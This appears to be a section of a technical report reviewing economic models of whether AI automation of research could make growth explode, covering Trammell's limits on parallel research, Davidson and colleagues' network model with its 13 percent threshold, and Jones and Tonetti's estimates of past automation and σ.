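Even with an accurate answer, we would not know how much faster AI progress becomes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's view that progress would double only if staff worked roughly 40 times as fast. The author guesses a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

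A small difference in assumptions can produce this seemingly large disagreement. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the amount of computing stays fixed. If researchers' work has a weight of 62 percent in research and computing has the rest, a fivefold speed-up doubles progress. If the weight of researchers' work is 51 percent, doubling progress takes a speed-up of about 40 times, and below 50 percent no speed-up is enough.

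In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures that companies could track, because tests of AI models mostly cover software engineering and leave out tasks with vague goals, long projects and the choice of what to work on. They suggest recording how researchers spend their time, how companies use their computing power, and what share of research spending goes to computing.

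A rising computing share could mean that AI is taking over more tasks, but the share is hard to interpret alone. In Jones's model, when σ is below 1 and AI gets much better at tasks it already does, the laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on them. The computing share could therefore stay flat while AI becomes far more productive. Records of how people spend their time would help distinguish AI taking over new tasks from AI improving at tasks it already does, since they show which tasks people have stopped doing.

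### When more researchers stop helping

The limits discussed so far come from tasks that AI cannot do, but Trammell argues that the number of useful researchers would be limited even if AI did every task.

In the ideas production function, doubling research input multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor no matter how many researchers there already are. Studies of patents find an average λ of 0.2, and even a value that low sets no upper limit on the speed of progress.

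Trammell gives the example of a robot factory where 1,000 engineers could double productivity in two years. Doubling it in ten minutes would require progress about 105,000 times as fast. With λ = 0.5, the equation implies that 11 trillion engineers could do it. In reality, no number of engineers could, because they would have to find possible improvements, install and test them, and then use the results to plan the next round.

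AI research has similar sequences. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment. A company also couldn't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, storing all the possible models would take so much space that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

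Trammell's second limit is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. He therefore adds a ceiling to the model:

effective research input = R or P, whichever is smaller

P is the largest research effort that current tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine. Trammell calls these tools "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of the robot factory would be one example, because it would let engineers test many changes at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. He thinks P has rarely held back research so far, because researchers were scarcer than ways to use them. Automation could change that quickly.

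Whether growth explodes now depends on how fast P rises as technology improves. Suppose research input is proportional to technology, λ = 1, and P rises as A^p. Trammell's three cases then become:

- If P rises at least as fast as research input (p of 1 or more), the ceiling never matters and the usual result holds.
- If P rises more slowly than research input but faster than research gets harder (p between β and 1), growth still explodes, but later.
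- If P rises only as fast as research gets harder (p = β), automation may raise the growth rate, but growth then stays exponential.

The table shows the effect for β = 0.5, starting when the ceiling has just been reached and technology is growing by 10 percent a year. The last row adds a slower rise in P, and growth then declines.

| p | Years until technology is 16 times as advanced | Years until it becomes infinite |
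|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 28 | never |
| 0.25 | 40 | never |

All four rows have an r of 2. In this model, an r above 1 is still necessary for self-improving research to explode on a fixed stock of chips, but it is no longer sufficient. Most estimates of r for software are only slightly above 1, so an explosion would generally require the ceiling to rise quickly. For example, if β is 0.9 and λ is 1, p has to be above 0.9. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence incomplete, especially for predicting when.

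### Why AI teams may work together better

Trammell gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling for AI researchers than for people. AI researchers can share results more easily, and new copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and the same view of a project, whereas a new employee needs years of education and then time to learn how the team works. Replacing people with AI could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal, though perhaps only once. If the number of AI researchers keeps growing quickly, it will eventually reach the new ceiling too.

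AI researchers presumably also won't leave to found rival companies, as human researchers do. Each one can become better at judging which experiments are worth running. A team with better judgement needs fewer experiments to make the same discovery, so this improvement could speed up research even when adding more researchers would not.

One clear disadvantage of today's AI teams is that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies to overcome this eventually because they can train models to differ from one another far more easily than they can change how people think.

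Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and a fixed period to work on it. Researchers would record how much progress each group makes, and at what size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. They would then give the agents better coordination tools and see whether larger groups become useful. Because every group starts from the same point and has the same amount of time, the results would separate the limits on parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

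A single round of this experiment would show the largest useful team size for one model on one problem. To estimate p, researchers would have to repeat it with each new generation of models and compare the rise in useful team size with the improvement in the technology. They would also need to include problems with longer experiments. NanoGPT trains quickly, so agents working on it can try many ideas in a day, but a company testing changes to its largest models may wait months for each result.

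## The network model: an explosion with 13 percent of tasks automated

Software, chips, general research and the production of goods all affect one another, so an estimate for one alone cannot show whether growth would explode. Davidson and colleagues combine all four in one model and find that growth explodes once AI takes over about 13 percent of the tasks that people now do in each sector. In a simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years. For both results, they assume that chip research stays as productive as it has been since 1971 and that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work.

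### One field, then two

Davidson and colleagues begin with a single technology and a constant number of researchers. Growth then slows whenever β is above zero, as in the basic equation.

They then let two fields help each other. If the fields are software and chips, and s measures the spillover that each receives from the other:

growth rate of software = chips^s(software) ÷ software^β(software)

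growth rate of chips = software^s(chips) ÷ chips^β(chips)

Growth explodes if the product of the two spillovers is larger than the product of the two difficulties:

s(software) × s(chips) > β(software) × β(chips)

Suppose β is 1 for software and 0.2 for chips. Suppose also that doubling chip technology speeds up software research by 32 percent (a spillover of 0.4), and doubling software technology speeds up chip research by 52 percent (a spillover of 0.6). The product of the spillovers, 0.24, exceeds the product of the β values, 0.2, so growth explodes, although neither field could accelerate alone. If better software did not speed up chip research, the product of the spillovers would be zero, and growth would not explode no matter how much chips sped up software research.

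Almeida and colleagues' model of AI and the rest of research is a special case, in which the spillover to each field equals that field's λ. Cunningham and colleagues build on this work and arrange the links of larger networks in a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which yearly progress in one field rises when one of the technologies improves by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This number measures how strongly the whole network amplifies progress once the fields settle into the proportions that the links produce. In the software and chips example, it is 1.03.

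### Output that pays for research

Fields also help one another through the economic loop, since higher output pays for more research. Charles Jones's *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026) gives a short proof of the condition that Aghion and colleagues found for this loop. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro supplied the proof in December 2025, when Jones asked for a cleaner one than Trammell's correction of the 2019 version.

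The proof rescales capital and technology so that the yearly increase in each depends only on the other. Leaving out constants and the wear on machines:

yearly increase in technology = capital^m

yearly increase in capital = technology^n

Here m is f(research) ÷ (1 − f(goods)) and n is θ ÷ β. Growth explodes if m × n, called the loop gain, is above 1. A rise in technology leads, through capital, to a further rise in technology. With a loop gain of 0.5, each rise is half the size of the one before and the effect dies away, whereas with a loop gain of 1.5, each rise is 1.5 times the size of the one before.

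Wear on machines does not change this threshold. Machines lose a fixed percentage of their value each year, but above the threshold the feedback adds a rising percentage, which eventually exceeds any fixed loss. Chips that last only a few years would therefore delay an explosion but not prevent it.

As long as people do all research tasks, f(research) and the loop gain are both zero, because spending more money cannot increase the population.

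### A workforce that money can buy

AI changes this by turning labour into a kind of capital. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the size of the AI workforce depends on how efficiently software uses computing, how much computing a dollar buys, and how much people have invested in chips:

AI workforce = software efficiency × chip performance per dollar × investment in chips

Software research and chip research each raise one of the first two factors, and higher output raises the third. All three therefore add AI workers, who can work in any sector where AI has taken over some of the tasks.

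Ord traces the basic idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 considered what would happen if AI took over improving computers. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, speed becomes infinite after four years. Solomonoff's example leaves out the growing difficulty of research and the cost of more chips, both of which the network model includes.

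The AI workforce is already growing quickly. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that the computing needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, and that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. If the computing needed to run a model falls as fast as the computing needed to train one, the potential AI workforce grows about tenfold a year. Part of this growth comes from companies investing a rising share of their income in chips, which cannot continue indefinitely.

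### What one doubling leads to

We can check whether growth explodes by supposing that the AI workforce doubles and tracing the effects through each sector. From here on, f is the share of today's human tasks that AI takes over, excluding tasks that machines already do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1.

- In software research, research input rises by a factor of 2^f. Software efficiency ends up higher by a factor of 2^(f × r).
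- In chip research, performance per dollar rises in the same way, with the r for chips.
- In goods production, output first rises by a factor of 2^(0.6 × f), because labour earns 60 percent of income. Ordinary machines and buildings then grow along with output, which brings the total gain to 2^f.
- In general research, which covers everything outside software and chips, technology rises by a factor of 2^(f × r). Once investment has caught up, output is higher by a factor of 2^(f × r ÷ 0.6).

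All these gains enlarge the AI workforce, so we multiply them. If the product is above 2, the original doubling supports more than a doubling, and growth accelerates. This is the same as requiring the exponents to add up to more than 1, which is Davidson and colleagues' condition:

f(goods) + f(software) × r(software) + f(chips) × r(chips) + f(general) × r(general) ÷ labour share > 1

The model uses an r of about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, based on the estimates from software and from Bloom and colleagues' data. The labour share is set to 0.6. The table shows the effect of doubling the AI workforce when AI does the same share of human tasks in every sector.

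| Sector | Weight in the condition | Gain if AI does 10% of tasks | Gain if AI does 15% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods (output) | 1 | 7% | 11% |
| Software (efficiency) | 1 | 7% | 11% |
| Chips (performance per dollar) | 5 | 41% | 68% |
| General research (effect on output) | 0.53 | 4% | 6% |
| All four together | 7.53 | 1.69-fold | 2.19-fold |

With 10 percent of tasks automated, doubling the AI workforce supports only a 1.69-fold increase, so the effect dies away. With 15 percent, it supports a 2.19-fold increase, and growth explodes. In their column, Davidson and colleagues express the threshold in dollars, writing that growth explodes when each dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar in output.

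When software and chips do not improve, this condition gives the same threshold as Aghion and colleagues', although the two are written differently. With AI doing all general research, the last term is 0.53, so an explosion also requires AI to take over 47 percent of human tasks in goods production. Machines already do 40 percent of all goods tasks when labour's share is 0.6, and adding 47 percent of the rest brings the total to 68 percent, which is the threshold from Aghion and colleagues' condition for an r of 0.32.

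### Why the threshold is so low

The four weights add up to 7.53, so the uniform threshold is 1 ÷ 7.53, or about 13 percent. The same method gives other thresholds.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum of weights | Share of human tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and chips | 6 | 17% |
| Chips alone | 5 | 20% |
| Software alone | about 1 | about 100% |
| General research alone | 0.53 | no explosion even at 100% |

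Chips account for two thirds of the total weight. If AI took over the same share of tasks everywhere except in chip research, the threshold would be 39 percent instead of 13. According to the column, automating a chip research task matters about ten times as much as automating a task in goods production, but the weights above give a ratio of five. They give a ratio of about nine between chip research and general research.

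A weight of 5 is probably too high, because it also reflects the help that chip research got from other fields and from cheaper computers. The condition has no separate term for direct help between fields, since the four sectors affect one another only through the AI workforce and output. The model also adds feedback from cheaper computers through automation, so it may count some of that feedback twice.

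The condition also requires that doubling transistor density doubles the number of AI workers a dollar can buy. If doubling density raised that number by only 41 percent, the weight for chips would be 2.5.

Software differs from chips because AI may soon be able to do most or all of the research. If r is 1, fully automating software research brings the sum exactly to the threshold. Software efficiency would then grow exponentially, and even a little automation elsewhere would make it grow faster than exponentially. So the high threshold for software alone is little reassurance if AI can take over software research much more easily than chip research.

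General research has a low weight because ideas there get harder to find quickly. Even if AI did all research in medicine, agriculture, energy and every other field outside computing, doubling the AI workforce would eventually raise output by only 45 percent. General research could still raise living standards greatly, but it could not cause an explosion without contributions from other sectors.

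### Growth near the threshold

Automation can raise growth substantially before it reaches 13 percent. Each increase in the AI workforce leads to a further, smaller increase, and these later rounds add up to more and more as the threshold approaches. With steady population growth, the model's long-run growth rate of output is multiplied by:

(1 − f) ÷ (1 − 7.53 × f)

When 4 percent of tasks are automated, growth is about 1.4 times its original rate. It rises to 2.3 times that rate at 8 percent, 3.6 times at 10 percent and 9 times at 12 percent. Davidson and colleagues themselves put the doubling point at 8 percent.

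This steep rise makes the threshold hard to recognise from growth data. An economy with 12 percent of its tasks automated would eventually grow many times faster than today without exploding. Just past the threshold it would explode, but Davidson and colleagues note that this could take many decades. In the simplest model of self-improvement, with λ = 1 and initial growth of 10 percent a year, the explosion takes 30 years if r is 1.5 and 210 years if r is 1.05.

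### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulate three cases, starting from recent trends in AI progress. The second column gives the sum on the left side of their condition.

| Tasks that AI takes over | Sum | Years until output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| All of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | about 9 |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | about 16 |

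(The paper's text swaps the times for 15 and 20 percent. The caption to its chart has them in the order shown here, which must be right because more automation cannot delay the explosion.)

The case with 20 percent automation has the highest sum but takes three years longer than the case with full software automation. The sum determines whether growth explodes, but when it explodes also depends on how fast the automated sectors are improving at the start. Software already improves much faster than general technology, so automating all of it has a large effect early.

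Most of the effect of automating 5 percent of tasks outside software again comes from chip research. In the six-year case, software research contributes 1 to the sum, chip research contributes 0.25, and goods production and general research together contribute 0.08. If AI did no chip research, the sum would be 1.08. Growth would still explode, but the sum would be much closer to the threshold and the explosion would probably come much later.

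The simulation also uses investment rates of 41 and 25 percent of output. Even the lower rate is higher than the share the United States now invests in everything from houses to software. Investing a larger constant share of output makes the loop run faster but not stronger, so investment does not appear in the explosion condition. With ordinary investment rates, however, the explosion would take longer than six years.

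Six years is also only enough time to build two or three generations of chip factories, but in the model, better chip designs and higher output enlarge the AI workforce continuously. The six-year figure shows how strong the feedback is under these assumptions, but it is too optimistic as a forecast of when output would rise.

### If human tasks are essential

All the thresholds so far assume that σ is 1. If σ is below 1, extra AI workers add less and less, which Davidson and colleagues' column calls "endogenous dampening". They consider such bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI, and find that a fixed automated share then never causes an explosion. (How low σ may be is the subject of the next section.)

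We can see why by replacing f in the condition with AI's share of a sector's spending on tasks. When σ is 1, this share equals the fraction of tasks AI does, however large the AI workforce becomes. When σ is below 1, the share falls as AI's work becomes more plentiful and therefore cheaper.

Suppose AI receives 20 percent of this spending in every sector, well above the 13 percent threshold, and takes over no further tasks. If σ is 0.5, doubling the AI workforce relative to the number of people lowers AI's share to 11 percent, so growth stops accelerating before the doubling is complete. If σ is 0.8, the share falls below 13 percent after almost three doublings, which take less than 11 months at the present pace of about a tenfold increase a year.

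AI can keep its share of spending by taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that growth still explodes if it does so fast enough. When all tasks are equally important, the required speed is:

growth rate of f ÷ (1 − f) ≥ (1 − σ) × growth rate of AI workers per person

The left side is the ratio of automated tasks to tasks that people still do. With σ = 0.5, this ratio has to rise by 41 percent each time the AI workforce per person doubles. The table starts with AI doing 20 percent of tasks and shows how many it has to do later to keep its share of spending constant.

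| Growth of AI workers per person | Tasks automated, σ = 0.8 | Tasks automated, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 20% | 20% |
| 2-fold | 22% | 26% |
| 1,000-fold | 50% | 89% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 80% | 99.6% |

If the AI workforce keeps growing tenfold a year, it will be a million times as large in six years. With a σ of 0.5, people's share of tasks would have to fall from 80 percent to 0.4 percent in that time. That is far more automation than the 13 percent in the headline result, and it would have to happen in chip factories, laboratories and the rest of the economy as well as in software.

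Automation at a steady pace can raise growth permanently, but an explosion requires automation to speed up as the AI workforce grows. People must have almost no tasks left by the time output would become infinite. Progress in AI could cause this speedup, because better AI can do more kinds of work. Tadepalli's condition for capability returns is the same requirement applied to software research alone.

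### Tasks that AI never takes over

If people keep a small fixed set of tasks and σ is below 1, even infinitely many AI workers could raise research input only by a factor of:

(1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

With a σ of 0.5, the increase compared with people doing all tasks themselves is at most 100-fold if people keep 10 percent of tasks and 10,000-fold if they keep 1 percent. With a σ of 0.8, the limit is 100,000-fold if people keep 10 percent.

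Growth could still accelerate for a long time before nearing such a limit. Suppose AI raises general research input 10,000-fold and input then stays constant. With a β of 3.1, growth returns to its old rate only when technology is about 20 times as advanced, an advance that would take about 175 years at the historical pace of 1.7 percent a year. An economy could therefore make extraordinary progress without meeting the condition for an explosion.

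Bottlenecks can also arise within software. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI model that depends on two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If each algorithm uses half of the compute, even perfecting one only halves the total. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows when the improvable parts no longer matter much.

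AI might also become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, without becoming much better at other work. Automation would then be complete in software research and low everywhere else. Since software research contributes about 1 to the sum, the outcome would depend on whether its r is slightly above or below 1. An explosion in software efficiency might still not cause an explosion in economic output.

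### Building and learning take time

In their column, Davidson and colleagues name three things that will affect whether and how fast growth explodes: tasks that remain "stubbornly human", physical constraints on building computing capacity, and how quickly AI can take over new tasks. They say their result describes what is possible.

Physical constraints matter more as growth speeds up. If chip factories and power plants always take at least a year to build, discoveries made in the last year before output is due to become infinite come too late to affect the supply of chips. Only software can still benefit from them, and with an r of 1 the software loop gives exponential growth at most. Growth could accelerate strongly for years, but output would stay finite unless the r for software were above 1. Even then, generation times would have to keep getting shorter, as Ord requires.

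The network model also leaves out Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* calls this ceiling a missing parameter in models of intelligence explosions.

The model may also be too pessimistic because it leaves out improvements in the intelligence of each AI worker. Ord points out that in models of this kind, better software only lets the same chips run more AI workers. AI companies can also make each worker more intelligent, and would presumably choose whichever combination of the two brings the fastest progress. Ord therefore regards the result as something of a lower bound on what could happen. More intelligent AI could also take over tasks that no number of less able AI workers could do, which would help to meet the speed condition.

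Cunningham and colleagues extend the economic loop to single companies. An AI company with better models earns more revenue, which it spends on computing for training, experiments and running AI researchers. This is already happening, and it can accelerate one company's progress even if GDP barely changes. A single company can usually buy more chips without raising their price much, but if the whole industry tries to at once, it has to wait for new factories.

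Their condition for acceleration adds these economic loops to the loop in which AI improves its own software. The software loop has a strength of about 0.56, based on their estimates of how much AI speeds up research. The threshold for acceleration is 1, so the economic loops would have to contribute another 0.44. Calculating that contribution requires five more quantities, including how much AI capabilities raise output and how much extra computing power for experiments speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

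## Jones and Tonetti's model: growth held back by tasks people still do

The network model's headline results assume that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume that it mostly cannot, and set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.3. They estimate how automation has raised US growth since 1950 and project the process forward. In their draft of March 2026, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues as before. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes, but this takes about 40 years.

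The March draft carries a warning that the numbers may change. The National Bureau of Economic Research released a newer version in November 2026.

### How automation raised growth in the past

In the model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. If a machine improves 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the worker it replaced, its advantage over the worker doubles in about 20 years. Productivity growth therefore has two parts:

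TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' advantage

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and all sources of progress not tied to particular tasks. Machines' advantage is how much faster they improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

To separate the two parts, Jones and Tonetti need the automation rate, which is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. No statistical agency records this rate, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. People's share of tasks fell from 67 to 19 percent, or by 1.7 percent a year. People still received 58 percent of income in 2023, as we would expect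 if the few tasks they still do are essential.

The rest is arithmetic:

- Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
- Automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this alone should have raised labour productivity by 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4 percent a year.
- That leaves about −0.1 percent a year for the baseline.
- TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so machines' advantage must have supplied about 1.3 points. Capital received 35 percent of income, which puts the advantage at about 3.6 points a year before rounding.

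The 3.6 points are a lower bound, assuming that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average task people keep. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at things people find hard, such as chess, and bad at things people find easy, such as walking. In the five industries they also studied, the lower bound ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers and electronics.

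Jones and Tonetti give an example that supports a baseline near zero. They suspect that a college graduate today would not be much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

They also calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any more tasks, US private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. The table shows how these results change with σ and the automation rate.

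| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage, private business (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Machines' advantage, computers | 6.9 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Machines' advantage, software publishing | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 | −1.0 |
| TFP growth lost without new automation, private business | 57% | 87% | 134% | – |

(All figures are lower bounds. A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen.)

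The results are much less sensitive to σ than to the automation rate. If ChatGPT's estimate of that rate is twice the true one, the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people in the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but repetition will not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time. The task lists could also bias the results because they include only work that existed in 1950. If people have moved into new kinds of work since then, machines may do less than 81 percent of today's tasks.

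The estimates have changed between drafts. In the January 2026 version, a closely related measure of machines' advantage was 5 points or more. Princeton BCF (2026), a finance centre at Princeton University, summarised a February seminar on the paper as attributing around half of past growth to automation.

### Evidence on the value of σ

Jones and Tonetti base their σ on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues supports an average elasticity of 0.3. Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise. Substitution is harder when the set of automated tasks stays the same, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits on σ.

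Jones and Tonetti also use computers' share of income as evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of income in US private business rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as expected when σ is below 1.

The fall in computers' share of income isn't enough to determine how far below 1 σ is. If computers had kept doing the same tasks while their output grew tenfold relative to the whole economy's, their share would have fallen by a factor of about 215 with σ at 0.3. It has fallen by less than a third since 2000, so either computers took over many new tasks or σ is closer to 1.

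A σ of 0.3 is also lower than the 0.5 Benjamin Jones uses for research tasks, and much lower than the value near 1 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for computer vision. It may still be right for the economy as a whole, where a firm often cannot make up for a missing electrician by doing more bookkeeping.

### Infinite software

Suppose AI became infinitely productive at some set of tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, GDP would be multiplied by:

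(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of US GDP, and to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of that share pays for cognitive work.

| σ | GDP gain from infinite software (s = 2%) | GDP gain from infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
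|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

(Jones and Tonetti give 18 percent instead of 19 for cognitive work at σ = 0.3.)

With σ at 0.5, the gain from infinite software about equals software's share of GDP. The economy would have all the software it could use, but the supply of houses, meals and nurses would not increase.

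Charles Jones uses the same reasoning in an essay for a wider audience, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but speed up the harm, since breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. For example, someone could use an AI highly skilled at software engineering to hack the financial system.

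*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reports a calculation in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and automating it raises GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2.

The formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, which implies that displaced workers stay idle. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, GDP would rise by another factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). At σ = 0.3, the gain from infinite cognitive work would then be 78 percent instead of 19 percent. Workers need time to retrain for new occupations, so the lower figure is more realistic for the first few years and the higher one for later decades.

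The example also assumes that unlimited software would not take over any new tasks, though much of the interest in AI software comes from the possibility that it might, by controlling robots or designing better ones. The gain it calculates is a one-off rise in GDP and leaves out any effect on research.

### The feedback loop

Jones and Tonetti's dynamic model adds research. Society spends a constant share of output on research, which uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so automation advances equally fast in both. For the ideas production function, Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from Bloom and colleagues, which gives β = 3 and r = 1/3 in this report's notation.

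New ideas make machines better at every task by the same percentage, and make people better by less. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks, starting with the ones that suit machines best. Φ (capital phi, unrelated to the φ above) measures the strength of the whole loop:

Φ = r × (people's gain + machines' gain × capital's share ÷ (1 − capital's share))

In the scenario where past automation continues, a 1 percent larger stock of ideas makes people 0.5 percent better at their tasks and machines 4.13 percent better at theirs. Capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent, which is about 0.57 times labor's share. Once investment has caught up, output per person is about 2.86 percent higher (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57). This pays for 2.86 percent more research, which eventually adds another 0.95 percent to the stock of ideas, so Φ is 0.95.

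In the computer scenario, the same 1 percent makes machines 9.96 percent better. Output per person rises by about 6.2 percent, and the extra research adds 2.06 percent to the stock of ideas.

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If it is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate:

long-run growth of output per person = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

With Φ at 0.95 and the population growing by 1 percent a year, output per person would eventually grow by 19 percent a year, without an explosion. If the population stopped growing, this growth would eventually fade away.

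| | Past automation continues | Whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage (points a year) | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Initial automation rate | 1.7% | 4% |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | – | 6.1% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |
| Income in 2060, compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher | infinite |

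In the past-automation scenario, growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075 according to the paper's introduction, though the labels on its chart suggest around 2060. Jones's May 2026 slides give almost the same later numbers for this scenario but higher growth in the computer scenario, at 13 percent in 2040.

Φ determines the outcome only if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Jones and Tonetti also simulate two alternatives. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes in both scenarios. If people always keep 3 percent of tasks, growth rises for a while and then falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the past-automation scenario, growth looks the same in all three versions for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from this century's growth data which version we are in.

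### Why an explosion takes decades even when Φ is 2

Φ measures how much further progress an improvement eventually causes, but not how soon. If the economy were a single loop without delays, the explosion would come after:

1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate) = 1 ÷ (1.06 × 0.042) = about 23 years

The simulation takes almost 40 years. Higher output first has to pay for research and new machines, and both build up gradually. The tasks people still do also hold back output until machines have taken over almost all of them. Halving people's share of tasks, from 19 to 9.5 percent, takes 17 years at the initial automation rate of 4 percent a year and 41 years at the historical rate of 1.7 percent.

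Growth has already fallen short of the computer scenario, which starts in 2020 at 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run US rate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on US productivity growth still appears small, and they think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. If machines everywhere started to improve at the computer industry's pace in 2026, the same path would bring growth of almost 10 percent in 2046 and an explosion before 2066.

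### Why idea difficulty drops out

β affects Φ through r. But Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation based on observed growth rates, and it doesn't contain β at all:

Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

With output growing by 3 percent a year, this gives (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.98 for past automation and 2.07 for computers.

β drops out because nobody can observe the stock of ideas directly. Suppose β were 6 instead of 3. The same research would then have produced half as much growth in ideas. But we know how fast machines and people actually improved, so each new idea must have been worth twice as much. Half as many ideas, each worth twice as much, leave Φ unchanged. What matters is how fast productivity has grown relative to research input, and in this model research input grows as fast as output.

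The two effects cancel only if β stays the same. If AI lowered β from 3 to 2.5 and each idea remained as valuable, Φ would rise from 0.95 to 1.14 and growth would explode. The model's result therefore depends less on how hard ideas were to find in the past than on whether AI will make them easier to find.

The approximation also shows why the computer scenario may be too optimistic, since the scenario combines the computer industry's automation rate with the 3 percent growth of the whole economy. In Bloom and colleagues' data, research on chips grew 18-fold in 43 years, or 6.7 percent a year. If the rest of the economy needed research to grow that fast to match the computer industry's progress, Φ would be 6.2 ÷ 6.7, or about 0.93. The comparison is rough because chips are only one part of the industry, but it suggests that a Φ of 2 requires faster progress than in the past, with much slower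 growth in research than chips needed.

### How close past automation is to the threshold

The past-automation scenario is so close to the threshold that small changes in the assumptions determine whether growth explodes. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, using the approximation above.

| Changed assumption | Φ | Long-run growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 41% |
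| σ is 0.2 | 0.88 | 7% |
| σ is 0.5 | 1.30 | explosion |
| People improve by 1% a year instead of 0.5% | 1.14 | explosion |
| Automation is half as fast | 0.57 | 1.3% |
| The unexplained drag on growth continues | 0.78 | 3.5% |

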